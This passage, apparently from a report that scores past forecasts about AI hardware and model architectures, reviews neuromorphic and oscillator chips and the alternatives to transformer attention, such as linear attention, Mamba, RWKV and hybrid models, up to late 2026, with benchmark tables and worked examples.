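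The main product was TrueNorth, which IBM unveiled in 2014. The chip was the size of a postage stamp, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses, and drew about 70 milliwatts. Reaching 100 trillion synapses would take about 390,000 such chips, which would draw about 27 kilowatts, not counting the power needed for communication between them.

TrueNorth's low wattage was also a poor guide to its efficiency on a given job. Dytckov and Daneshtalab (2016), in *Computing with hardware neurons*, found that analogue spiking circuits needed roughly a tenth of the energy of conventional ones for a single operation. But when they scaled published figures for whole systems to one small task, finding edges in an image of 18 by 18 pixels, the spiking systems used one to two orders of magnitude more energy than the conventional ones. TrueNorth used about 5 microjoules, against 0.01 to 0.02 for conventional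 digital chips. The researchers admitted that the scaling was crude, but the explanation holds up. The spiking systems needed a long train of spikes to carry each 8-bit number, and the memory and wiring around the neurons used far more energy than the neurons themselves.

SpiNNaker, a University of Manchester project, simulates spiking neurons in software on large numbers of small ARM cores. Its head, Steve Furber, had helped design the ARM processors found in most phones. *Robustness of spiking Deep Belief Networks to noise and reduced bit precision* describes a SpiNNaker chip with 18 cores, which fetch the details of a connection from shared memory only when a spike arrives.

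SpiNNaker was mainly a tool for brain research, so its designers did not promise to beat GPUs. Its machine learning results were modest. *Benchmarking Spike-Based Visual Recognition* reports 92.99% accuracy on handwritten digits, a task on which LeCun's convolutional networks had passed 99% in 1995. SpiNNaker used less energy in that study, but the comparison was with a desktop PC simulating the same spiking network. *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* found that SpiNNaker was about as efficient as ordinary processors at simulating a brain and less efficient than a GPU.

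Intel released its Loihi chip to researchers from 2017 and Loihi 2 from 2021. In 2024 it built Hala Point for Sandia National Laboratories from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, with 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses and a maximum power draw of 2,600 watts. That is about a ninth of the neurons and 1/800 of the synapses in IBM's 2011 goal, for 2.6 times the power. At full draw Hala Point uses about 2 microwatts per neuron, while a brain with 100 billion neurons uses about 0.0002 microwatts per neuron. IBM set no deadline, but 15 years is ample time, so this report scores the claim "stalled".

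The IBM team behind TrueNorth, the best-known spiking chip, got its best results on deep learning after dropping spikes. In 2023 Dharmendra Modha, who had led TrueNorth, presented NorthPole, a chip that keeps TrueNorth's idea of placing memory next to the processing units but runs ordinary neural networks with 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers. IBM reported that on a standard image-recognition network, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia GPU made with a similar 12-nanometre process. However, the GPU dated from 2017, and NorthPole has only 224 megabytes of memory, so a large model has to be spread over many chips.

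### Two forecasts from 2017

By 2017 many neuromorphic researchers defined success as supplying efficient chips for deep learning. IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* covered a workshop that March where they discussed their prospects. Furber said there was "no compelling demonstration of a high-volume application where neuromorphic outperforms the alternative". Optimists thought commercial products for server farms could appear in as little as two years. The products didn't appear, so the claim is rated "stalled".

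IEEE Spectrum asked Furber when the field would be able to produce low-power components for mobile phones. He said five years, with 80% confidence, which set a deadline of mid-2022. The date and the probability make this one of the most useful forecasts in this history. The wording is slightly loose, since it is easier to make a component that "could" go into a phone than one that does. A few small companies were selling spiking processors by 2022, and a lenient judge might accept those. But the article was about whether neuromorphic chips would take deep learning into phones, and no mass-market phone had a neuromorphic processor by the deadline, so on that reading the score is "stalled".

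Phones did get chips for running neural networks, much sooner than Furber expected. Apple put its Neural Engine, a conventional low-precision accelerator, into iPhones in September 2017. Furber was right about the demand, but the incumbents met it first. In 2021, a year before the deadline, he and Davidson published an analysis explaining why rate-coded spiking networks had so little to offer. One miss at 80% confidence does not show that he was a bad forecaster, because one in five such forecasts should fail.

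Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, made the opposite claim in the same article. He said that TrueNorth's demonstrations used an early, less accurate kind of deep learning, that its energy advantage would disappear at equal accuracy, and that neuromorphic approaches were "nowhere close on accuracy". Dally had an obvious interest in the outcome, but his energy claim has held up well for ordinary images, where Yan and colleagues' spiking networks matched the accuracy of their non-spiking twins and usually needed more energy. It holds less well for data that arrives as events, and his claim about accuracy is now out of date.

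The article also described a shortage of tools and trained engineers for neuromorphic chips. A researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said that moving a network onto TrueNorth was still a challenge, while nearly every web company had engineers who could program conventional chips. This is an example of what Hooker called the hardware lottery, since spiking networks had fallen behind for lack of tools and engineers before anyone could test them on equal terms.

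### Accuracy, then and now

Lemaire and colleagues give a fair snapshot of 2022, because they trained spiking and conventional versions of the same networks.

| Task | Conventional accuracy | Spiking accuracy | Spikes per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 95.1% | 88.4% | 0.10 |
| Google Speech Commands (spoken keywords) | 93.6% | 91.8% | 0.14 |
| NCARS (cars seen by an event camera) | 93.4% | 93.5% | 0.08 |

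Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes, so a moving car produces a stream of events and the still background produces almost none. The spiking network matched the conventional one on event-camera data but scored nearly seven points lower on photographs. A photograph contains no timing information, so the spiking network has to process the same picture several times.

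The gap on photographs has since narrowed. Yan and colleagues compared a conventional network that scored 78.27% on ImageNet with a spiking version that scored 78.23%. The spiking version needed ten time steps and an estimated 2.2 times as much energy. QKFormer, a spiking transformer from 2024, reached about 85.7% after training only on the standard ImageNet images. The best conventional systems had passed 90% by 2021, though they trained on enormous additional image collections. Spiking networks are therefore a few years behind on ImageNet.

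*SpikeAD* shows how close spiking and conventional networks have become on object detection. On drone images, its medium-sized model beat a widely used conventional detector, YOLOv12-M, by 2.9 points while using 2.8 times less energy. It came within 0.9 points of a stronger detector, EDNet-M, while using 3.4 times less energy. These energy figures count only arithmetic, which is the measure that most favours spiking networks.

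The field long lacked a common benchmark like ImageNet. In 2025, about 100 researchers from universities and companies published NeuroBench to provide one. One of its tracks scores a network independently of the hardware it runs on, by its accuracy, memory use and number of additions and multiplications. The other measures time and energy use on real devices. The first set of tasks included learning new spoken words from a few examples, detecting objects with an event camera and predicting a monkey's movements from its brain signals.

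NeuroBench made it much harder to pick a weak baseline, because it also accepts conventional networks. In its first event-camera results, a conventional detector was clearly more accurate than a hybrid with spiking layers, but the hybrid needed far fewer operations. The tasks are small and none involves a large language model, so a good score can support claims about sensors but not about replacing data-centre GPUs.

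### Spiking language models

SpikeGPT was the first generative language model to run entirely on spikes. It had versions with 46 million and 216 million weights, the larger about a thousandth of the size of GPT-3. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats SpikeGPT's reported saving of about five times on neuromorphic hardware, and notes that there is still much less spiking work on language than on images.

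In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary open-weight transformer, into two models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. They trained these further on about 150 billion tokens, roughly 2% of what training a similar model from scratch needs, and reported performance comparable to open-source transformers. The smaller model took less than a hundredth as long as the baseline to begin answering a four-million-token input.

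We can learn almost nothing about spikes from that speed-up, because Pan and colleagues also replaced standard attention with linear attention and with attention to a short window of recent tokens, so the amount of computation no longer grew with the square of the text's length. Both models ran on conventional GPUs made by the Chinese company MetaX. On a GPU, each spiking neuron outputs a whole number, the count of spikes it would have sent. A neuromorphic chip could in principle unpack that number into separate pulses, and 69% of the pulse slots would be empty. Pan and colleagues offered this as a guide for future chips, but they did not run the models on a neuromorphic chip.

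Yan and colleagues' calculation suggests that unpacking values into spikes would increase energy use. They modelled a spiking version of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, running for 15 steps, and found that it used 3.8 times as much energy as the equivalent 4-bit network. Spike rates in their smaller language tests were around 30%. At that rate, a chip uses less energy if it sends every slot, including the empty ones, than if it sends an address for each spike. The spiking network then sends 15 one-bit slots for each value while the 4-bit network sends four bits, a ratio of 3.75. The gap grows with the range of values, because doubling the range takes one more bit but about twice as many slots.

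Researchers have responded by using fewer spikes. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026), each neuron fires once or not at all. Yan and colleagues tested this kind of code on images, and the spiking network needed less energy than its non-spiking counterpart in seven of 12 cases. *Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) converts two families of language models, OPT and Llama, into spiking networks and does count the energy of moving data. However, its figures come from formulas and circuit designs, not a working chip.

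Work on real neuromorphic hardware is rarer. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a 2025 project by Steven Abreu and colleagues, who adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. They reported preliminary results of up to three times the speed at half the energy of transformers on a small GPU for portable devices. The gain is respectable, but a model that small can do very little by the standards of 2026. No developer has set a date for spiking language models to lead, so the score is "open", but the evidence on energy currently counts against them.

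### "Up to 478 times faster"

In July 2026, researchers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a new chip in the journal *Science*. Chik (2026) reported in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* that it could reconstruct complex brain surfaces in less than half a second. The headline is more specific than most such claims because it gives a number and names a competitor.

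The GPU was Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model that Nvidia had since replaced twice. The task was to reconstruct the folded surface of the brain's cortex, which has little in common with running a language model. The figure of 478 was the best case in a range that began at 50.

刁 (2026), in *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世*, also compares the new chip with the best specialised accelerators for this type of calculation. It was 3.82 to 36.27 times faster and used 11.75 to 24.73 times less power. Dividing the range of speedups over the GPU by the range over these accelerators gives about 13 at both ends. If the two ranges describe the same runs, a specialised accelerator was already about 13 times faster than the A100, and the new design accounts for the rest, which is still a large gain but less than a tenth of the one in the headline.

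The gain comes from how the chip chooses time steps. The chip runs networks that describe continuous change, such as a smooth shape gradually folding into a cortex. A computer calculates this change in steps. Steps that are too long make the result unstable, and steps that are too short make the calculation too slow, so a conventional program repeatedly tries a step, measures the error and adjusts. The new chip uses phase-change memory, whose cells store values as electrical conductance. This conductance drifts predictably after programming, and the team used the drift to search for the right step.

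The same kind of cell also stores the network's weights and multiplies by them in place. A voltage across a cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up without a separate step. This is called in-memory computing. It aims to reduce the energy used to fetch numbers, the largest item in the energy calculation. It doesn't need spikes, which play no part in 刁's account of the chip. Analogue circuits are less exact than digital ones, though, and need converters to turn currents back into numbers. Drift is normally one of their faults, so a design that uses it is clever but may not suit other tasks. The developers have medical uses in mind, including surgical navigation and brain-computer interfaces, which are much narrower than the headline's comparison with GPUs suggests.

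### Oscillators

Unconventional AI, a start-up that raised $475 million in December 2025, wants to replace the neuron with an oscillator, a device that gives off a signal at regular intervals. Its chief executive, Naveen Rao, previously led Intel's AI platforms group. *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (Deutscher, 2026) describes six image generators that use between 1,024 and 16,384 linked oscillators, trained on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images.

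The idea is easiest to see in the standard textbook model of linked oscillators:

$$\frac{d\phi_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \sum_j K_{ij}\,\sin(\phi_j - \phi_i)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is how far oscillator $i$ is through its cycle, $\omega_i$ is its natural speed, and $K_{ij}$ is how strongly oscillator $j$ pulls oscillator $i$ into step with itself. Two strongly linked oscillators soon synchronize. Thousands of oscillators with well-chosen links can settle into a pattern that encodes an image. Physical oscillators would settle without performing any multiplications, so they should use less energy.

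Un-0, however, runs on a conventional computer that simulates the oscillators, calculating every pull between them one after another. The models therefore show that such a system can make images, but they don't test the energy claim. Building the hardware will raise problems that a simulation avoids. For example, linking every pair of the 16,384 oscillators would take about 134 million connections on a chip. The images are also small and low-resolution, far behind those of commercial generators. The score is "open", as it is for Extropic's probabilistic chips.

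### Low-power sensing

Spiking networks do best when the input is mostly silence and arrives over time, and the device has very little power. A sensor that listens for a keyword or watches for movement meets all three conditions. Processing a spoken keyword over many time steps adds no delay, because the sound takes a second to arrive anyway, whereas a photograph has to go through the network repeatedly. The network can also be small enough to fit on the chip. Lemaire and colleagues cite tests in which Loihi was more efficient than conventional processors and GPUs on small networks but less efficient on larger ones.

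Small power savings matter a great deal in such a device. A common coin battery holds about 2,400 joules, enough to run a one-milliwatt chip for 28 days or a 0.1-milliwatt chip for about nine months. Furber's phones were a harder target because their owners charge them every night.

Medical monitors are a plausible use for spiking networks. *Balancing Energy Consumption and Detection Accuracy in Cardiovascular Disease Diagnosis* uses one to diagnose heart disease from electrical and sound recordings of the heartbeat. It estimates energy by counting operations, so a maker of wearable monitors would still need to measure a real device and compare it with the main alternative, a low-precision conventional network on a cheap microcontroller.

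Prophesee sells event cameras, Innatera launched a microcontroller with spiking circuits for sensors in 2025, and BrainChip sells an event-based processor. Neuromorphic chips therefore get the score "niche". The niche is still tiny. BrainChip, one of the few publicly traded specialists, reported revenue of about $400,000 for 2024.

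## Replacements for attention in language models

Alternatives to attention replace one component of the transformer and run on ordinary GPUs, so developers can try them at much lower risk than neuromorphic chips. Their supporters usually promise equal quality with far less computation on long texts. The reduction in computation is easy to check, but quality has proved much harder to measure.

### The cost of comparing every token

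A language model reads from left to right, so each token draws on itself and on every token before it. The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and so on, which gives a total of

$$1+2+\dots+n=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

Standard attention in a language model compares each token with itself and every earlier token, which takes 500,500 comparisons for a 1,000-token text. A text of 100,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, is 100 times longer but takes 5,000,050,000 comparisons, almost 10,000 times as many. Every layer repeats this work.

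Attention also uses memory. While a model writes, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token. IBM's Granite 4.1, a transformer with 30 billion weights and full attention in every layer, needs 256 kibibytes per token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. At 100,000 tokens, its cache takes up about 26 gigabytes.

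In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that computing attention takes quadratic time, however well it is programmed, unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. Dubach treats this as a limit on the transformer. But the proof also means that any faster method must compute something other than attention, and may lose something by doing so.

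By mid-2023, researchers had proposed dozens of alternatives to attention that needed less computation. Gwern, an independent writer who kept a long list of them, concluded that none had replaced standard transformers in more than a few niches.

### Linear attention

Full attention scores a query $q_t$ against a key $k_i$ with an exponential of their product. The exponential ties the two together, so the model has to work out every pair separately. Linear attention replaces it with $\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)$, where the function $\phi$ transforms each query and each key on its own. The query is then the same in every term and can move outside the sum:

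$$\sum_{i\le t}\big(\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)\big)\,v_i = S_t^{T}\phi(q_t),\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)\,v_t^{T}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of token $i$, and $S_t$ is a matrix of fixed size. The model uses a second running total to compute the sum of the weights, then divides by that sum to get an average. A text of 100,000 tokens now takes 100,000 updates and 100,000 lookups.

The saving costs precision. Suppose a text says that Anna has locker 12, Ben has 47 and Cara has 30, and that their keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The query for Anna is (1, 0), which overlaps by 1 with Anna's key, by 0 with Ben's and by 0.6 with Cara's. Taking $\phi$ to leave these numbers alone, linear attention returns

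$$\frac{1\times 12+0\times 47+0.6\times 30}{1+0+0.6}=18.75$$

which is nobody's locker. Full attention can learn to multiply the overlaps by 10 before the softmax. Anna's entry then gets 98% of the weight and the answer is 12.3. Multiplying by 10 doesn't help linear attention, because the factor cancels out.

Longer keys and a better choice of $\phi$ both help. Keys of length 128 leave room for 128 entries that don't overlap. But a long text has far more than 128 things in it, and the model must select what to store before it receives the queries.

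One remedy is to let old entries fade. Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, multiplies $S$ by a fixed number slightly below one at every token. With a factor of 0.999, an entry keeps 37% of its strength after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The fading removes useful entries, such as Anna's locker number, along with the clutter.

### State-space models and Mamba

State-space models reached nearly the same place from control theory, where engineers use them to describe systems such as an aircraft that changes over time. The basic recurrence is

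$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1}+B\,x_t,\qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input for token $t$, $h_t$ is the running summary, and $y_t$ is the output. In early versions, training fixed $A$, $B$ and $C$ once and for all, so the model gave a name and a comma the same treatment.

Mamba calculates $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ afresh from each token. Its update is roughly

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1}+\Delta_t B_t\,x_t$$

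The entries of $A$ are negative. For an entry of −1, if the model gives a comma a step size of 0.01, the summary keeps 99% of its old value and takes in almost nothing from the comma. If the model gives the first word of a new topic a step size of 3, the summary keeps only 5% of its old value, which makes room for what follows. Gu and Dao call this mechanism "selection", and it is the main thing Mamba adds.

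These recurrences also avoid the problem that held back older recurrent networks, which could not spread the steps of a text over many processors. If $h_1=a_1h_0+b_1$ and $h_2=a_2h_1+b_2$, then

$$h_2=a_2a_1\,h_0+(a_2b_1+b_2)$$

so two steps merge into one step of the same form. A chip can merge neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and get through 1,024 steps in ten rounds.

By 2026 the two families had become similar. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) groups Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 and the newer Gated DeltaNet as recurrent mixers that differ in how they fade old entries and write new ones.

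Gated DeltaNet changes the way the model writes. Suppose Anna moves to locker 20. Plain linear attention adds a second entry for Anna, and a later lookup blends 12 with 20. Gated DeltaNet first looks up what the grid already holds for that key, and writes only the error. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba gives the rule as

$$e_t = v_t-\alpha_t S_{t-1}^{T}k_t,\qquad S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t\,e_t^{T}$$

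where $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old grid survives and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly to write. With both close to one, the lookup gives 12, the error is 8, and the corrected entry reads 20. The model calculates $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the current token, much as Mamba calculates its step size. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a version with finer control over the fading.

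### RWKV and xLSTM

RWKV and xLSTM are attempts to revive recurrent networks without attention layers. Bo Peng, a programmer, started RWKV as an open-source project. In its 2023 version, the weight of an earlier token depends on that token's key and on how long ago it appeared, and a gate calculated from the current token controls how much of the resulting average passes through. Peng and his collaborators trained models of up to 14 billion parameters and reported results close to those of transformers of similar size, such as Pythia.

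Sepp Hochreiter co-invented the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before the transformer, and in 2024 his group published a redesign called xLSTM. One of its two kinds of unit stores key-value pairs in a matrix, much as linear attention does, and the other keeps a more traditional memory. The group reported better results than transformers, Mamba and RWKV, but only compared models with up to about 1.3 billion weights. A version with seven billion weights followed in 2025.

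The best evidence for RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba came from models much smaller than the leading transformers of the time. A cheap way to test such methods at a larger size is to take a trained transformer, replace its attention with a linear method and train it a little more. RWKV's developers did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, up to the version with 72 billion weights.

*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compared these conversions with a much cruder method, which uses the original transformer without extra training and lets each token attend only to the first four tokens and a short window of recent ones. The first four are kept because transformers learn to put unneeded attention on the first few tokens and fail badly without them. The scores for one of the models are typical.

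| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | General knowledge (MMLU, multiple choice) | School maths (GSM8K, written answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, full attention | 83.2% | 75.1% |
| Window of 64 tokens | 79.5% | 0.0% |
| Window of 512 tokens | Not given | 52.8% |
| Converted to RWKV | 76.6% | 44.1% |

The 64-token window is too short for practical use, as its maths score shows, yet it lowers the MMLU score by less than four points. MMLU therefore barely tests whether a model remembers what it has read. Many reports of linear methods "matching" attention rest on MMLU and similar tests.

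The study's results for a model called QwQ-32B look wrong. The windowed version's scores are identical to the original's on six tests, so the window was probably never switched on. Without that model, the windowed versions keep an average of 92.5% of the original MMLU score instead of 93.2%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

All the models did badly at recalling facts from longer texts. In the test, a model reads a passage with a fact hidden in it and is then asked for that fact. In the hardest version, with a 4,000-token passage, Llama-3.1-8B limited to a 128-token window found the fact 12.6% of the time. Two conversions that combined linear attention with a window of the same size scored 0% and 0.2%.

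These results are strong evidence against low-compute conversions. They are much weaker evidence about models trained with linear layers from the start, as Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues acknowledge. The study also did not test hybrids that keep some full attention.

### MiniMax goes back to full attention

MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025 by the Chinese developer MiniMax, was one of the largest early hybrids. It interleaved Lightning Attention with full attention, as did the company's M1 reasoning model. But M2, a model with 230 billion weights that MiniMax released in October 2025, used full attention in every layer.

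*Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* gives the reasons. Haohai Sun, who led the initial training of M2, writes that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on MMLU and the other usual tests. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires linking several facts, such as which building Anna works in and who holds the keys to it. The team created new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not be sure that those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model.

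His other reasons were practical. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once a sequence reaches a few thousand tokens. In practice, memory access limits the speed of many linear designs, even during training, and they are more sensitive to rounding errors. M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning.

Models that replace the KV cache with a running summary also complicate prefix caching, in which a server saves its work on the beginning of a conversation and reuses it for the next message. The server can cut a KV cache at any token, but to reuse a running summary it needs a copy saved at exactly the point where the reused text ends.

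*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports figures for a different experiment, in which MiniMax switched some layers of M2-sized models to sliding-window attention partway through training.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
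| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from materials in the prompt (MTOB, one direction) | 60.0 | 45.0 |

The usual tests again show no drop in performance, and the drop appears only at 128,000 tokens or when the model has to learn from its prompt. After further training, the windowed model did slightly worse on software tasks and much worse on one customer-service test (21.0 against 32.5), though it did better on another.

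This is good evidence about sliding windows but weaker evidence about linear attention, for which MiniMax gave no figures. Sun adds that models learn to use distant context early in training, so changing the layers later may not be a fair test of the new ones.

Supporters of hybrids took the reversal seriously. Scholak (2025), whose team was building hybrid models, asked in *Trouble in LA LA Land* whether MiniMax had killed efficient attention. A day later he updated the post to cover Kimi Linear, a new model from Moonshot AI. *Kimi Linear* claimed the opposite, that a linear hybrid had for the first time beaten full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning.

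MiniMax later moved away from full attention. Its M3 model of June 2026 uses sparse attention, in which a small, low-compute scoring step picks the most relevant blocks of earlier text and exact attention runs only on those blocks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a model with 109 billion weights performed on a par with its full-attention equivalent while using 28.4 times less attention compute per token at a length of one million tokens. M3 kept full attention in three of its 60 layers, and its successor in October used it in none. Sun was therefore right that attention would come to need less compute, but MiniMax's version still looks up individual tokens.

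### Hybrids with a few attention layers

In 2024, the Israeli company AI21 showed that a hybrid with only a few attention layers could work in a commercial model. According to Dubach, its Jamba model handled 256,000 tokens at three times the speed of Mixtral, a transformer that, like Jamba, activates only part of its weights for each token.

American developers followed in late 2025. Trilogy AI's *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs* lists hybrids from IBM, Arcee AI, Allen AI and Nvidia, all released within three months. IBM's Granite 4.0 used nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, and IBM promised memory savings of over 70%. Some of the interest in hybrids has since faded, as the 30-billion-weight Granite 4.1, released in April 2026, has 64 attention layers and no Mamba layers.

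The best public comparison comes from the Qwen team, which trained three versions of a model with 25 billion weights, three billion of them active for each token. The first used full attention in every layer. In three out of four layers, the second used Gated DeltaNet and the third used a sliding window of 128 tokens. Across nine benchmarks, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8%, the window hybrid 51.2% and full attention 49.9%. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the full-attention model on every benchmark except a coding test.

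The claim here is stronger than most, because the method that uses less compute also gave better results. But the models were small and trained on 480 billion tokens, compared with the 29 trillion MiniMax used for M2. All nine benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or code on fairly short inputs. A 128-token window beat full attention on them, which suggests that they give little advantage to models with long memory. The Qwen team says the results don't show which component causes the gains.

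It is still uncertain how many attention layers a hybrid model needs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls Qwen's ratio of three linear layers to one attention layer a sweet spot that three teams found independently, and says that 1:1 wastes memory and 7:1 loses recall. But Ant Group's Ling models have used 5:1 and 7:1, and Nvidia's largest Nemotron 3 uses 4:1. Switching off the linear layers in a finished model raised its perplexity (roughly, the number of next tokens it is choosing between) more than 35,000-fold, while switching off the attention layers raised it about 82-fold. These results show that the model depended on both kinds of layer, but not how well a model trained without one of them would do.

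Raschka's gallery gives a rough measure of how far hybrids have spread. It lists 61 models dated between 1 May and 23 November 2026, nearly all open-weight.

| What the layers do | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Most carry a running summary, the rest use attention | 17 |
| Most use a sliding window, the rest attend to the whole text | 22 |
| Sparse or compressed attention | 10 |
| Short convolutions in most, attention in the rest | 4 |
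| Full attention in every layer | 8 |

At least seven of the 17 hybrids reuse another hybrid's design, so they represent fewer than 17 independent decisions. All 61 models use attention, and none uses RWKV or xLSTM. But full attention in every layer has also become rare, and most models without it use forms of attention that need less computation rather than a running summary.

The gallery's memory figures help explain that choice. The caches below grow with the text, and the fixed-size parts come on top.

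| Model | Design | Cache per token | Cache at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 (30 billion weights) | Full attention | 256 KiB | 26.2 GB |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 69 linear layers, 24 attention layers | 27 KiB | 2.8 GB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion) | 48 Mamba-2 layers, 12 attention layers | 12 KiB | 1.2 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 flagship (1.6 trillion) | Compressed and sparse attention only | 9.6 KiB | 1.0 GB |

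Kimi K3, which uses linear layers, stores about a tenth as much data per token as a transformer with a hundredth of its weights. In 2023 that would have been a strong argument for linear layers, but DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, now stores even less per token without them. The mainstream approach improved while its rivals were being developed, as also happened to neuromorphic chips when conventional chips began using 8-bit numbers.

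### Kimi K3 and the leaderboards

In late 2025, hybrids were still outside the mainstream. Raschka wrote in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that the largest and most capable open-weight models, from DeepSeek R1 to MiniMax-M2, still relied on versions of the original attention.

This stopped being true in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. K3 scored 57.1 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, fourth of 580 models, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9, while the next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. K3 also topped the WebDev Arena, where people compare coding results without knowing which model produced them. No open model had previously beaten every closed one on a blind coding benchmark, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi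 K3 Technical Report*.

These results show that linear layers can work in large models, but not that they made K3 good. Kimi (2026) attributes "approximately 2.5×" better scaling than its previous generation to a package that combined linear layers with a new way to pass information between layers, changes to how the model activates its weights, and better training data. The company also says that K3 trails the best closed models overall and has a noticeable gap in user experience.

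There is less evidence on long texts. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K3 scored 90.4% when it kept its full history in a window of one million tokens and 91.2% when software condensed the history at 300,000 tokens. K3 can evidently work with a long history, but the test doesn't show how often it needed a detail from much earlier. The Qwen team found that regular full-attention layers were particularly important for long texts, which fits the losses MiniMax measured.

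Two of MiniMax's practical objections have weakened. Moonshot AI contributed code for prefix caching with linear layers to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. It reports that over 90% of the input in coding work now comes from the cache. The Qwen team's new code runs Gated DeltaNet two to three times faster than the earlier standard version. The objection about evaluation has held up better. In one Qwen experiment, removing token position information from the attention layers made little difference in early training, but after later training the model was much more likely to keep writing without stopping.

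### Unpublished designs

Any verdict on replacements for attention is limited because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architecture of their best models. Outsiders can't say whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol uses full attention, sparse attention or a running summary in most layers. Claims such as Dubach's, that the transformer runs every frontier system, are reasonable guesses about these models. The survey he cites, by Fichtl and colleagues, found no non-transformer among the top ten models on any major benchmark, but the architectures of any closed models in those rankings were also unpublished.

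Google's open Gemma 4 models and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models mix sliding windows with full attention. This is only weak evidence about the companies' best models, which might use a different design. Prices for long inputs don't show which design a model uses either, since sparse attention and linear attention both make long inputs cheaper.

If the leading closed models turned out to be hybrids, running summaries would have a much stronger record than the public evidence suggests. But if those models all used attention throughout, K3 would look more like an impressive exception.

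### The argument over a successor

Some of the people most invested in the transformer expect it to be replaced. Dubach quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told students he would bet on another architecture bringing as big a gain over transformers as transformers brought over LSTMs. Dubach points to the proof about quadratic scaling and expects hybrids to come next, with attention as one component among several. He also cites Alman and Yu's result that for some tasks every subquadratic method has a theoretical gap, which is an argument for keeping at least some attention.

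The main reason for caution comes from Sun, who thinks nobody would bother with linear or sparse attention if compute were unlimited. On this view, cheaper attention is a way to save money, and it is worth the trouble only if it matches full attention on everything, including coding, reasoning and long agent sessions. Moonshot AI and the Qwen team disagree, since both report models that are better as well as cheaper. Sun also expects cheaper attention to become more worthwhile, because texts are getting longer faster than GPUs are improving.

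The two sides could settle much of this with a larger version of the Qwen team's experiment. They would train a full-attention model, a sparse-attention model and a linear hybrid on the same data at M2's scale, then test them on multi-hop questions over several hundred thousand tokens. This would be expensive, and Sun complains that harder tasks need far more compute to give a clear answer.

Forecasters have mostly bet on the transformer. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* stood at 97% for yes. A leading model counts as a transformer if it is still recognisable as a modified one, and the market resolves to no only if the new design differs from transformers as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. One trader bet on yes because laboratories would be unlikely to risk a large training run on a new architecture, much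 as Rush had argued about his wager with Frankle. Moonshot AI took some of that risk with K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, but K3 keeps a quarter of the attention layers and the rest of the transformer, so it would probably still count as a transformer under the market's rule.

"Absorbed" fits this family best. "Stalled" would fit the models with no attention at all, if Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM are given until the end of 2026, but it leaves out how widely developers now use their central idea. "Overtook" would be too strong, because hybrids make up fewer than a third of recent models in Raschka's gallery. Even Moonshot AI still relies on attention. For K3.1 Pro, the version of Kimi K3 that it released in November 2026, it changed the 24 attention layers from full to sparse attention but did not replace them with linear ones.

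## Recursive reasoning models and world models

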